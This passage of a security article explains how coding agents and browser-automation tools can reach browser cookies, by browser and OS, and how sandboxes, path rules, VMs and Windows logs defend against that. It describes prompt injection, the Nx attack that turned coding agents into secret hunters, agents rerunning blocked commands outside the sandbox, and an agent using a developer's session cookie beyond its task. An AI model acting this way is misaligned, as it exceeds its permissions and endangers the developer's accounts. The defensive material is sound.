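| Claude in Chrome | An action or a site, unless an automatic mode decides | One action, one session, or until the user revokes it | Those on sites that the user or the automatic check allows |
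| Codex extension | A site | One chat, or until the user removes it | Those on allowed sites |
| Playwright's extension | A connection, starting from one tab | Until the connection ends; with a token, new connections need no approval | Probably all those signed in within the profile |

Approving one site at a time is safer than approving a whole profile, but some sites matter much more than others. An agent with access to the user's email may be able to request a password reset at another service and read the reset message, so approving the email site could in effect approve other accounts too.

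### Saved sign-in files inside a project

Automated tests often need a signed-in user, and signing in again for every test is slow. Playwright can sign in once, save the cookies and site storage to a file, and load that file at the start of later tests. Playwright's *Authentication* suggests keeping the file in a `playwright/.auth` folder inside the project.

The file is JSON, a plain-text format. It works in both Chromium and Firefox, so neither browser's encryption key protects it. An agent that can only read files can take a working session from it without using a key store. The file is also inside the project, the one place where a coding agent almost always has permission to read.

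Playwright's developers warn that the file may contain cookies and headers that someone could use to impersonate the user or the test account. They strongly discourage adding it to a repository, even a private one, and tell people to put its folder on Git's ignore list. This keeps the file out of the shared code, and some search tools will skip it, but an agent can still open it by name.

The risk depends on the account. A session for a test user on a test server may be worth almost nothing. But the example in the documentation signs in to GitHub, and a developer in a hurry could easily use a personal account. Projects that test several roles may have one file for each role, including an administrator. The files stay until somebody deletes them, unless the developer saves them in the output folder, which Playwright empties before every test run.

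An agent can also create such a file from the developer's everyday browser. Playwright's *Attach & Detach* describes a workflow in which the agent's tool connects to the running Chrome, works in the existing tabs, and then saves the sign-in state for later sessions that run without a visible window. The developer approved a connection, but the saved cookies remain after it ends. App-bound encryption on Windows or the Keychain on a Mac may still protect the original cookies in Chrome's database, while the text file holds readable copies.

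After an agent has worked in a signed-in browser, it's worth asking what it saved. Deleting a saved file removes that copy, but if the agent has logged the contents or sent them elsewhere, the user also has to end the session at the site.

### Profiles that agents keep between runs

A tool that starts its own browser needs a profile for it. Using a new profile keeps the agent out of the developer's normal accounts, but that profile also stores sessions once somebody signs in there. Both of the main tools save the profile to disk by default.

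| Tool | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright MCP | `.cache/ms-playwright-mcp/` | `Library/Caches/ms-playwright-mcp/` | `AppData\Local\ms-playwright-mcp\` |
| Chrome DevTools for agents | `.cache/chrome-devtools-mcp/` | `.cache/chrome-devtools-mcp/` | `.cache\chrome-devtools-mcp\` |

These folders are in the home directory, outside both the project and the browser's usual location. The tools let a developer choose another folder, which could be inside the project.

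Playwright's *Profile & State* explains that each project gets its own profile, so a login made for one project doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Google's tool instead shares one profile across all its instances and doesn't clear it between runs. If a developer signs in to a company dashboard for one task, an agent working on an unrelated project a month later may start out signed in to it, provided the session hasn't expired.

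The cookies in these profiles often have weaker encryption than those in the developer's own browser. One reason is the default settings in Playwright and in Puppeteer, which Google's tool is built on. The other is that app-bound encryption on Windows doesn't cover non-default folders.

Both tools have an isolated mode, which the developer has to turn on. In this mode, Playwright writes nothing to disk, and Google's tool uses a temporary folder that it deletes after the browser closes. Someone then has to sign in again for each session or load a saved sign-in file, which raises the problem of where to keep that file. Playwright's separate command-line tool keeps cookies in memory by default and loses them when the browser closes.

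## What a coding agent with read access to the home directory can obtain

An agent that isn't connected to the browser has to work from the files in the profile. Whether it finds a usable session there depends on the browser and on whether the agent can only read files, can also change them, or can run programs. Most developers probably accept their agent's default settings, which in Claude Code and Codex let commands read nearly every file the developer can read.

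### Reading, writing and running commands

Somé and colleagues tested browsers against three types of attacker, all with only an ordinary user's rights, adding one ability at a time. The read attacker can copy files from a browser profile and send them to another computer. The write attacker can also change the profile. The execute attacker can also run commands, but can't necessarily replace the browser or install new programs.

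These attackers don't need conventional malware. Someone could get read access by using a shared Linux computer whose home directories are open to other users, or by persuading the victim to send the folder. A malicious archive that unpacks files outside the intended folder could give an attacker write access. For execute access, the researchers point to malicious packages that developers install.

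An attacker with only read access to the home directory could take over sessions in Firefox but not in Chromium, where it got only unencrypted data such as the browsing history and saved form data. On a Linux computer without a keyring, however, read access is enough to take over Chromium sessions too.

With write access, the researchers also obtained Chromium sessions by copying a site's encrypted cookies into cookie entries for a site they controlled. An attacker could make that site the browser's home page instead of waiting for the user to visit it. Saved passwords in both Chromium and Firefox were vulnerable to a similar attack.

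A coding agent usually resembles the execute attacker because it normally runs commands. If the developer limits it to tools for reading or editing files, it resembles one of the weaker attackers.

### Chromium now ties each cookie to its site

Chromium has since changed its cookie database in a way that should stop the copying attack. The source code from Chromium (2012) includes a history of the database format. Version 24, dated August 2024, adds a hash of the cookie's domain, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the site's name, to the encrypted part:

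stored value = version prefix ‖ Encrypt(key, SHA-256(domain) ‖ cookie value)

When Chromium loads a cookie, it decrypts the value and checks that the hash inside matches the site in that row. If an attacker copies the encrypted value to another site's row, the check fails because the hash belongs to the original site. Chromium 131, from autumn 2024, added a separate error for cookies that fail this check.

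This is close to Somé and colleagues' recommendation to encrypt the site's identity together with the value and compare the identity after decryption. Although their paper is from 2025, the attack it describes presumably used the older format, so the finding that write access defeats Chromium's cookie encryption is out of date, at least for simple copying.

Write access is still dangerous because the change covers only cookies, and a profile also contains settings that control the browser's behavior. The researchers added malicious extensions to Firefox and Chromium by editing profile files. An extension with enough permissions can use the user's sessions from inside the browser, after the browser has decrypted the cookies. The researchers also made the browsers trust a false certificate authority, which let them read encrypted traffic after redirecting it through their own server.

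Chromium checks that installed extensions haven't changed, but Somé and colleagues found that the check could take long enough for malicious code to run before it finished. Chromium's team reproduced this problem. Vivaldi, another Chromium-based browser, didn't have the check turned on.

These attacks take effect only when the user next starts the browser. An agent is unlikely to carry one out by accident, but it can unintentionally read a cookie database during an ordinary search.

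### Which sessions each level of access exposes

The table applies when the user is signed in to the computer, the profile is in its default folder, and no sandbox blocks the agent. "Write access" means the agent can read and change the profile but can't run programs. On macOS 27, the Firefox and Chrome entries apply only if the agent also has Full Disk Access or permission for the particular folder.

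| Browser | File-only access | Command access | Write access to the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Yes, the cookies are in plain text | Yes | Yes, by reading alone |
| Chrome on Linux, with a keyring | No, the secret is in the keyring | Yes, usually without a prompt while the keyring is unlocked | Possibly, through a planted extension |
| Chrome on Linux, without a keyring | Yes, once someone decrypts the copy with the published key | Yes | Yes, by reading alone |
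| Chrome on macOS | No, the secret is in the Keychain | Only if the user approves the Keychain prompt | Possibly, through a planted extension |
| Safari | Yes, but only with Full Disk Access | Yes, but only with Full Disk Access | Yes, but only with Full Disk Access |
| Chrome on Windows, DPAPI | No, decryption needs the user's Windows account | Yes, without a prompt | Possibly, through a planted extension |
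| Chrome on Windows, app-bound encryption | No, the service doesn't release the key | Only with a bypass, administrator rights or control of the open browser | Possibly, through a planted extension |

"Yes" means that the agent, or someone it sends the files to, can get a cookie that the site would normally accept while the session lasts.

The Safari row differs from the study, in which an attacker with read access got Safari's history but no sessions. The researchers examined `Library/Safari`, which doesn't hold Safari's cookies.

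"Possibly" is there because the extension attack may no longer work. The researchers demonstrated it on Chromium in general and mostly give Linux examples, and browser makers may have tightened their checks since.

An agent that can only read files can get sessions from Firefox, Chrome on Linux without a keyring, and, with Full Disk Access, Safari. It can't turn the Chrome file into a login by reading alone, but anyone who receives a copy can. An agent that can also run commands can get sessions from Chrome on Linux with a keyring and Chrome on Windows with DPAPI, normally without a prompt. Only Chrome on macOS and Chrome with app-bound encryption are harder for such an agent to get sessions from.

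### What browser makers say about these attackers

The browser makers' replies to Somé and colleagues depended partly on how the attacker reached the files. Chromium's security team considers an attacker who already has local file access to be outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. The researchers had also found that a website could reach browser profiles through the File System Access API, a Chromium feature that lets websites open folders the user selects. Chromium's security team called that a serious vulnerability and agreed to block access to more folders through the API.

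The website attack requires the user's cooperation, so the researchers tested how readily people would give it. They asked participants to download a questionnaire, fill it in and upload the answers. Of the 38 with valid responses, 19 chose steps that together would have let a malicious site reach the whole disk. The questionnaire was harmless, and all 19 could have uploaded their answers in a safer way. The study was small and its participants were paid to complete the task, though a real attacker could also offer money.

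Vivaldi replied that protecting files was the operating system's job, and Opera gave the report low priority because the attacker already had access to the file system. Mozilla's team was the most receptive, but asked where the browser would keep the encryption keys and how much encrypting a whole profile would slow the browser down.

A company can encrypt cookies to make theft harder without promising to treat every successful theft as a bug, though the researchers find it contradictory to encrypt them against attackers who are out of scope. A developer who reports that a coding agent has read a browser profile shouldn't expect the browser's maker to treat it as a flaw. The agent's maker has more control over whether the agent can read the profile, through the agent's default settings.

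### What Claude Code and Codex can read by default

Claude Code's sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what Claude's commands can do, is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, it works on macOS, Linux and WSL2. On native Windows, Claude Code always runs commands without it.

With the sandbox off, commands have the same file access as the developer, and Claude Code relies on permission prompts to control them. But it treats a fixed set of commands as read-only and runs them without asking in every permission mode, unless the developer has turned on a setting that restricts reads outside the project. The set includes the standard tools for displaying a file, comparing two files and searching for text. In automatic mode, a classifier may review such a command first.

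In a test, a developer named Freitag asked Claude Code to compare a key file in a project with another one outside it. Claude Code read both without a permission prompt. It didn't go beyond its instructions, but the same read permission would let it open a Firefox cookie database that nobody had mentioned.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox limits where commands can write and which sites they can contact, but by default they can still read the whole computer except for certain blocked directories. Anthropic warns that these reads can include credential files, and says Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* also notes that the default sandbox allows reads anywhere in the home directory, and calls this "not ideal".

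Turning on the sandbox can remove an approval prompt, because in its default mode Claude Code automatically approves most sandboxed commands on the grounds that the sandbox contains them. If Claude writes a script to decrypt Chrome's cookies on a Linux computer without a keyring, the script could run without the approval it would normally need with the sandbox off and manual approval on. The developer would lose a chance to stop the decryption, although the sandbox would provide a barrier against sending the decrypted cookies to an unapproved site.

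Claude's own file-reading tools run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead. The University of Vermont makes the same distinction in an August 2026 guide for people who have to set up both controls. MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, so an agent connected to the developer's browser through one of them keeps that access when the sandbox is on.

OpenAI's Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally limits writing to the current project and temporary folders, and gives commands no network access. It asks before running a command that needs more access. The page also says the sandbox typically limits what Codex can touch to the project, which could suggest that Codex can't read other files.

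Codex can read files outside the project folder unless the user restricts its access. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from mid-2026, gives a sample configuration that blocks these reads, but the user has to add it to the standard settings. Codex's developers made read access configurable in February 2026 but left full access as the default, according to a note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that on Windows, too, Codex can read files on the user's computer but can write only to the project folder.

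Even Codex's "read-only" mode doesn't stop it from reading a browser profile, because the mode restricts what Codex may do with files but not which files it may open. Its full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

The two agents also behave differently when the sandbox can't work. Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen rules, while Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a standard security policy stops the sandbox from isolating commands until the developer adds an exception. Developers who turn on the sandbox should therefore check that it works.

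### Whether a sandboxed command can reach the key store

If a sandbox blocks the key store, an agent that can run programs can obtain roughly what it could by only reading files. Whether the sandbox blocks the key store depends on the operating system and on settings with no obvious connection to browsers.

On Linux, programs normally reach the keyring through a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same computer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Unix sockets only if the developer has installed an optional filter. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can probably request Chrome's secret from an unlocked keyring and decrypt the cookies, as an unsandboxed command can.

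The configuration that makandra suggests for Claude Code stops commands from reading most of the home directory but allows every Unix socket. With those settings, a command might be able to get Chrome's cookie decryption key through a socket, but it couldn't read the encrypted cookies. If the developer later relaxed the restriction on reading files, the command could get both.

OpenAI describes an allowlist for Unix sockets that starts empty, so a sandboxed Codex command probably can't reach the keyring by default. But the allowlist is part of an optional network filter, so a developer who gives commands network access without that filter may not have the same protection.

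The socket setting also matters in WSL2, because WSL uses a Unix socket to start Windows programs. A sandboxed Claude Code command can start a Windows program unless the optional filter is installed, and that program could use DPAPI under the developer's account. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation said the sandbox blocked these launches. The October version says the sandbox blocks them only if the filter is installed, so developers who followed the earlier version may have less protection than they expect.

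On native Windows, Codex has a stronger sandbox mode called "elevated". Despite the name, this mode can run commands under separate Windows accounts with fewer rights than the developer's, according to OpenAI. DPAPI's keys belong to a particular account, so these commands shouldn't be able to decrypt the developer's cookie key. OpenAI describes the alternative "unelevated" mode as a weaker fallback.

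On a Mac, the sandbox's rules list the system services that a command may contact. Programs need some security services to check website certificates, so an agent's developers have a reason to allow them. *Tighten macOS Seatbelt sandbox permissions*, a change in a development branch of the code editor Zed, groups the keychain service with certificate checking and allows both. The released version of Zed and other agents may differ. Unless an agent's rules clearly block the keychain service, it is safer to assume that a command can ask for Chrome's secret and that the Keychain prompt is the remaining protection.

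Sandboxes also make it harder to reach an open browser. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to services on the developer's computer, including any Chrome debugging port. On macOS, the sandbox also blocks Apple Events, which one application can use to control another. Developers can turn off either restriction, and some will need to, for example to test a local web server on a Mac.

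### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A readable session does no harm until someone uses it or sends it elsewhere. This could happen through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, code comment or other text that the agent reads. The instructions might be to find cookies and send them to an address, or to use them on the developer's computer.

Anthropic says in *Beyond permission prompts* that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which developers use to sign in to other computers. OpenAI warns that prompt injection can make Codex follow untrusted instructions. Codex's web search uses stored results instead of live pages by default, partly to reduce exposure to such instructions.

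These are warnings and design decisions rather than reports of thefts, and there seems to be no documented case in which planted instructions led a coding agent to steal browser cookies. Each step is plausible, since the agent can read untrusted text, open the cookie files and run commands. But that doesn't establish how often an attacker could get a current model to carry out all the steps, and the rate probably varies a good deal between models.

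Network restrictions make it harder to send a stolen cookie to an attacker. A sandboxed Claude Code command starts with no approved sites, and Codex's commands have no network access. An attacker would need the developer to approve a connection, or would have to use a site that was already allowed. Allowing a broad address such as GitHub's could be enough, because anyone can have an account there. The agent could also write the cookie into a project file, which the developer might later publish without noticing.

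A network allowlist doesn't prevent the agent from using the developer's session on an approved site. If the list includes the developer's code host, the agent may be able to send the developer's browser cookie there and act with more rights than the project's access token gives it.

Codex can also send approval requests to a second AI model. According to OpenAI, this reviewer looks for data theft and for attempts to find credentials, but it checks only actions that already need approval. Reading a cookie database inside the sandbox doesn't need approval under the default settings, so the reviewer would not check that step. It might catch a later request to send the contents out.

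### Malicious packages and the Nx attack

A package can steal a session without influencing the agent's model. Packages often run a script during installation, and if an agent installs one, the script gets the same access as the agent's other commands. The risk may be the same whether the agent or the developer chose the package.

Somé and colleagues cite reports of packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, that stole session cookies, saved passwords, extension data and entire browser profiles. These packages were ordinary malicious code that didn't depend on a coding agent. An agent adds to the risk mainly by installing packages more often, or with less checking, than the developer would.

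In August 2025, attackers published on npm altered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software projects. When someone installed one on Linux or macOS, a script looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line coding agents. It started any it found with permission prompts turned off and instructed them to search the computer for files worth stealing.

The request covered the home directory, including `.config` and `Library/Application Support`, where browsers keep their profiles. The targets were private keys, configuration files in which developers often store passwords, and files related to cryptocurrency wallets. The list included "Local Storage" and "IndexedDB", which hold site data inside a browser profile, probably because wallet extensions keep data there. It did not include cookie databases. The agents were supposed to record only each file's location. The malicious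 script then collected the contents and published them in repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts.

The attack is evidence that criminals will use a developer's agent to search the home directory, and that such a search can extend into browser profiles, but it isn't evidence of cookie theft by an agent. The attackers could have added cookies to the list with one more word, but they might have gained little from it, since their script could have copied the cookie databases from the standard folders without an AI model.

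A sandbox around the victim's usual agent would not necessarily have stopped this, because the script started a new copy of the agent with options the script chose. If the developer's agent had installed Nx inside a sandbox, the script and any program it started would have run inside it too, but if the developer had installed Nx from an ordinary terminal, they would have run outside any sandbox. An allowlist that included GitHub might also have let the stolen data through.

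### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent may also use a session without permission because it helps with the task. For example, a developer might ask for a report from a company dashboard where the agent has no account, and the agent might use the developer's session cookie from the browser profile to get it. This can happen without bad intentions if the agent treats every readable file as something it may use.

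According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code may rerun a command outside its sandbox when the command fails inside it. With manual approval, the developer sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed. In automatic mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the command, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. The option exists for tools that don't work in a sandbox, but Claude could also use it after the sandbox has blocked access to a cookie file or the keyring.

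A rule that allows a particular command also lets that command run outside the sandbox, so a developer who saved such a rule months earlier might see no prompt.

There seems to be no documented incident of a coding agent taking cookies from a developer's profile on its own initiative. One could easily go unreported, because the task would succeed and the developer might never ask how the agent signed in.

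### The same request on Ubuntu and on Windows

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code with its default settings and manually approves any command those settings don't allow automatically. The developer is signed in to a company dashboard in Chrome and asks Claude to find out why a script can no longer download a report from it. Claude searches the home directory for the dashboard's address, expecting to find a configuration file.

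On the developer's Ubuntu computer, which has a simple desktop without a keyring, the search needs no approval. It finds a match in Chrome's cookie database, because Chrome leaves site names unencrypted. Claude now knows that a session probably exists, but the search hasn't revealed the cookie's value.

To get the cookie's value, Claude would have to run a program that decrypts it with the published key. Claude Code would normally ask the developer to approve that program. If the developer approved it as one more step in fixing the script, the operating system wouldn't block it. The program wouldn't need to contact a key store, so there would be no second prompt and no failed request in a log. Claude could then add the cookie to the download script, and the script would work. The developer might be pleased, and might also save a working login in the project's files.

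On a Windows computer with app-bound encryption, the same search could find the same site name, unless Chrome was open and had locked the database. But an ordinary library for importing cookies would fail to decrypt the `v20` values, so Claude would have to ask for another way to sign in or use a malware technique. The developer would be more likely to notice a downloaded bypass tool than a few lines of decryption code in a longer script.

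If the developer used Firefox, the two computers would offer the same protection, which is none once the agent can open the profile.

If the developer turned on Claude Code's sandbox on the Ubuntu computer, the sandbox would still allow the search, and in its default mode it would let the decryption program run without a permission prompt. The download would then trigger a prompt for permission to contact the dashboard's address. The developer would have good reason to approve it, since downloading the report was the task, and the prompt would not show that the script was signing in with a browser cookie.

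## Keeping browser profiles out of an agent's reach

A developer can keep an agent away from browser sessions by blocking its access to the profile folder, which contains the cookies, and to the key store, which provides the key that decrypts them. Most sandboxes control access to these separately, so blocking one may leave the other open.

Blocking the profile folder protects the cookies whether or not the browser encrypts them, and also hides the history, the site names and the sign-in tokens in site storage. An agent might still get Chrome's key from the key store, but it would have nothing to decrypt unless it found a copy of the cookie database elsewhere, such as in a backup.

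Blocking an agent's access to the key store protects only cookies encrypted with a secret key. Firefox's cookies can be read without a key, and Chrome on Linux without a keyring encrypts cookies with a publicly known key, so only blocking access to the profile folder protects these cookies.

| Browser | If only the folder is off limits | If only the key store is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | No cookies | Working cookies |
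| Chrome on Linux without a keyring | No cookies | Cookies that anyone can decrypt |
| Chrome with a secret key | No cookies, but perhaps the key | Encrypted cookies, readable history and site storage |
| Safari | No cookies | Working cookies, if the terminal has Full Disk Access |

Neither measure restricts an agent that the developer has connected to an open browser.

### Known browser folders or the whole home directory

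The easiest rule is to block the agent from opening a list of known browser folders. This causes almost no inconvenience, because ordinary programming tools don't read browser profiles. But it protects only the profiles the developer remembers to list. On Linux, the easiest to miss belong to browsers installed as Snap packages, which keep their data in the `snap` folder, or as Flatpak packages, which use `.var/app`. Ubuntu installs Firefox as a Snap, so a rule for `.mozilla` may protect an empty folder there. A profile that the user has moved has no standard path. The list also needs to include the data folders of Electron apps and the profiles that browser-testing tools keep.

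Denying read access to the home directory and re-allowing the project covers all of these except profiles stored outside the home directory. Anthropic documents this setup for Claude Code. When two read rules overlap, the rule with the narrower path applies, so the agent can still read the project while the rest of the home directory stays blocked.

Reehals (2026), in *Claude Code sandbox*, recommends the same setup and describes two problems with it. First, developers usually re-allow the project with a dot, which means "this folder", but this works only in the project's own settings file. In the user's general settings, the dot refers to Claude's configuration folder, so the project stays blocked. Second, re-allowing the project also re-allows any secrets inside it, including the sign-in files that Playwright saves in `playwright/.auth`. The developer can deny that folder separately, but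 tests that Claude runs in the sandbox then can't use the saved login.

In WSL the home directory is the Linux one, so this setup leaves the Windows browser profiles under `/mnt/c` readable unless a separate rule blocks them. Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, without needing any path rules. It should also cover the Windows drives, since WSL mounts them.

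Many programming tools keep files in the home directory, so a sandbox that denies access to it needs exceptions. The configuration that makandra published in June 2026 re-allows 13 paths, including the project, the Git settings, two language version managers and several caches. It also runs every Git command outside the sandbox, because agents sometimes need to merge or rebase. Exceptions need to be narrow. On Linux, re-allowing all of `.config` to fix one tool would expose Chrome's profile and those of most Electron apps, and re-allowing all of `.cache` would expose the profiles kept by Playwright's and Google's agent tools.

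### Claude's own tools need a separate rule

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to protecting credentials from Claude Code, denies sensitive paths in both the sandbox's read rules and the permission rules, because the sandbox doesn't cover Claude's file-reading tool. On Linux, a denied folder is hidden from sandboxed commands, so they get a "no such file" error. On a Mac, they get "operation not permitted".

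Permission rules against particular commands, such as those that display a file, aren't enough. Magpie's guide calls such rules advisory because Claude can run the same program by its full path or from inside a script, and the command's text then doesn't match the rule. The operating system enforces the sandbox's path rules however Claude runs the program.

Several other settings affect whether the rules hold:

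- **Retries outside the sandbox.** Strict mode turns these off, and the developer then has to deal with tools that don't work inside the sandbox.
- **Excluded commands.** These run with the developer's full access. If an excluded command runs a script from the project, Claude can edit the script first and so get the same access.
- **A sandbox that can't start.** A setting makes Claude Code exit instead of carrying on without one.
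- **MCP servers and hooks.** Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. To confine them and local MCP servers, a developer has to put the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary.

The University of Vermont advises organisations to use centrally managed permission rules for paths that Claude should never open, because users can't override them. Users can add exceptions to the sandbox's read rules unless the administrator locks those rules too.

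### Agent Safehouse and Codex

Agent Safehouse is an open-source macOS tool that runs a whole coding agent in a sandbox. It denies everything by default, then allows what a developer's tools usually need. According to its *Default Assumptions (Allow vs Disable)*, the agent can't list the home directory or read arbitrary files in it, and browser cookies and session data stay off limits even if the user turns on an option that lets the agent communicate with browser extensions.

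This is a better default for browser sessions than Claude Code's or Codex's, because the developer doesn't have to know where the browsers keep their files. But the developer has to turn on separate options if the agent needs the clipboard, Docker, full Xcode builds or many other features. An agent that tests pages in Chrome also needs its own option, and must launch Chrome without the browser's own sandbox, which normally confines malicious pages. The `wide-read` option makes the whole disk readable, and Safehouse labels it high-risk.

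Codex can deny access to folders through its permission profiles, which were still in beta in mid-2026. OpenAI's example denies the Documents folder and reopens one folder inside it, and the same pattern works for denying the home directory and reopening a project. But Codex ignores these profiles if any configuration file it loads contains an older sandbox setting, so a developer could write a rule and never notice that it has no effect. Outside macOS, exact folder paths are safer than wildcards, because Codex may search for matching files only once, before the sandbox starts, and could miss any created later.

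Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its Codex users, warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer, regardless of configuration. Later versions may well have fixed this, but the warning is a good reason to test. The developer can put a harmless text file in the browser's folder and ask the agent to read it, once with its file tool and once with a command. Both attempts should fail. The agent has to run the command itself, because commands the developer types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

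### Blocking the key store on Linux and macOS

On Linux, a sandbox that blocks Unix sockets stops a command from getting Chrome's secret from the keyring, even while the keyring is unlocked. According to Zed's documentation, the editor's sandbox blocks these sockets for its own agent, in part because a command could use D-Bus, the desktop's message bus, to start a program outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks them only if the developer has installed an optional filter.

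Databases, Docker and ssh-agent also use Unix sockets, so blocking every socket can break a project's tests. makandra allows all of them so that sandboxed commands can reach the database, which leaves only its folder rules to protect Chrome's cookies. Allowing individual sockets by path, as Codex can, is a better compromise as long as the list doesn't include the desktop's message bus.

A rule that blocks the agent's access to the home directory also protects the keyring file, which matters if the keyring has a blank password.

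On a Mac, the sandbox has to block connections to the system service that handles Keychain requests and prevent reads of the user's keychain file. It must also stop commands from starting programs outside the sandbox, because those programs could make the Keychain request instead. Zed's sandbox blocks access to Launch Services and launchd, the two parts of macOS that could start such programs. Agent Safehouse blocks the standard command for opening files and apps unless the user allows it.

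Some agents and plugins keep their own logins in the Keychain and stop working without it. Agent Safehouse's *Overview & Philosophy* explains that Safehouse opens Keychain access if the user asks for it or if it is required by the chosen agent's profile. In the second case, access opens without the user requesting it, so the user should check which profile is active. When the Keychain is open, the user should answer "Deny" to any unexpected prompt for Chrome's key. Safehouse's rule against reading browser data would still keep the cookies themselves away from the agent.

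If the sandbox blocks access to the Keychain, Git and cloud clients that save their passwords there also can't sign in from the sandbox. The developer has to supply a separate token, ideally one with fewer rights.

### What Windows offers

On Windows, the Claude Code and Zed sandboxes work only in WSL. Codex has a native Windows sandbox with an "elevated" mode that uses separate accounts. These accounts should keep the developer's DPAPI keys out of the agent's reach, but they do not hide the browser profile.

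Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to be able to read whatever the developer can read. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's home directory, so the setup program gives the accounts that run these commands access to the developer's. OpenAI introduced the separate accounts mainly to make network blocking reliable, because Windows Firewall can apply a rule to an account but not to a single group of commands. As a result, a Codex command on Windows may be unable to decrypt Chrome's cookies but still able to read every Firefox session.

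OpenAI has since stopped the setup from granting access to the `.ssh` folder and a few others, according to a February 2026 note in *windows-sandbox-rs*, a copy of the sandbox's source code. It made the change because OpenSSH reports a problem when another user can read its keys. The note doesn't list browser folders, so developers should deny access to those in a permission profile.

Codex needs an administrator's approval to set up the elevated mode. If the setup fails, which is most likely on a company laptop, Codex may switch to the "unelevated" mode. OpenAI's *Windows* describes this mode as a restricted version of the developer's own account. DPAPI works by account, so a command in this mode can probably still use it to decrypt the older kind of Chrome key.

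### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

A developer can also run the agent under a separate operating-system account. That account has its own home directory and its own keyring, Keychain or DPAPI keys, so it lacks both the developer's cookies and the keys to decrypt them. The account must not have administrator rights, because those would let the agent read the developer's files. On Linux, the developer should also check that other users can't open the developer's home directory, because some systems allow it.

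Running the agent under a separate user account uses features that every desktop system has, but it's awkward from day to day. The developer has to install and configure the tools a second time, and both accounts need access to the project, including permission to edit files the other creates.

A container gives the agent its own filesystem, with access to only those folders on the host computer that the developer mounts. Anthropic points out that putting the whole agent in a container also confines its file tools, hooks and MCP servers, which the command sandbox doesn't. The container protects browser sessions only if the developer doesn't mount the home directory or give the container access to the desktop's message bus or the Docker socket. A program with access to the Docker socket could start another container with the home directory mounted.

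A virtual machine is stronger, because it runs its own operating system kernel. Docker offers one for coding agents. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the only host files the agent can read are the mounted project and a shared folder of agent skills, and no policy setting can change this. The agent can connect only to destinations that a rule allows. If it needs a credential, a proxy on the host adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the credential without seeing it. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic follows a similar principle in its own products, where credentials kept outside the sandbox can't leak from it.

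Developers can accidentally undo this protection by starting Docker's tool from their home directory. The tool mounts the current folder unless they name another, so the virtual machine can then read every browser profile in the home directory. Mounting only the project folder avoids this, but the virtual machine can still read any saved sign-in files inside the project.

The agent can also affect the host later through the files it writes. If the agent changes a build script in the mounted project and the developer runs it in a terminal on the host, the script has the developer's full access and can open the browser profile. Zed's documentation gives similar examples involving Makefiles, language servers and Git settings. Reviewing the changes helps, but running the project's code only inside the virtual machine helps more.

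Virtual machines are also the least convenient option. The agent can't use the tools already installed on the computer, so it or the developer has to install them again. The agent also can't work in the developer's everyday browser, which keeps the browser profile out of reach but rules out some tasks. OpenAI considered using Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, for Codex but rejected it because Codex has to work directly with the developer's project and tools. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox.

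### A second browser profile

Creating another profile in the same browser doesn't keep an agent out of the first one. Chrome normally stores the two side by side with a shared encryption key, so an agent that can read one can usually read the other.

A second profile can still limit the loss if the agent works only in that profile and the developer uses it to sign in only to accounts with few permissions. These might include a company dashboard account that can view reports but not change settings, or a code host account with access to a single repository. The profile should not contain a session for the developer's main email or the company's single sign-on, since either could give access to other accounts.

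Giving the agent its own browser profile and accounts restricts it only if rules also block access to the other profiles. Otherwise, the protection depends on the agent not reading them. The developer has to create and maintain the extra accounts, and the company may have to pay for them.

### Spotting a theft in the Windows logs

Google (2024) describes how to detect a program that uses DPAPI to decrypt Chrome's data. Chrome labels its encrypted data with the browser's name, and Windows can include this label in a log entry whenever a program asks DPAPI to decrypt it. The method combines two kinds of event:

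1. Event 16385 records the DPAPI request, the label on the data and the ID number of the program that asked.
2. Event 4688 records each program as it starts, with its ID number and its location on disk.
3. The administrator's software matches the numbers and raises an alert if a program other than the browser decrypted the browser's data.

Windows reuses process IDs, so the software has to match each request to the process that most recently started with that ID before the request. Google tested the method with a public password-stealing script, and the logs recorded Python decrypting data labelled "Google Chrome". A coding agent's script would probably leave similar log entries.

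Windows does not save event 16385 or log program starts by default, so an administrator has to turn on both. An older DPAPI event, number 4693, is easier to enable but always lists the same Windows process, so it can't show which program stole the data. Google also suggests recording full command lines. These could show which script an agent ran, but they sometimes contain passwords.

The logs record only a program's location, so malware that has injected code into Chrome looks the same as Chrome itself. They also miss attacks that don't call DPAPI, such as copying cookies from Chrome's memory or retrieving them through remote debugging. Google hoped that a greater risk of detection would deter attackers who want to stay hidden. That risk seems unlikely to influence an agent that is trying to finish a task, though the logs would still show what it did.

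Reading Firefox's cookies involves no decryption, so an administrator has to monitor access to the files rather than decryption. Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, publishes a rule that flags any program other than a known browser that opens a browser profile folder. The rule relies on Windows event 4663, which requires file auditing, and it raises false alarms for any browser missing from its list. By default it runs once an hour and leaves out the latest ten minutes, so it detects an access 10 to 70 minutes after it happens, by which time a thief could already have used the session.

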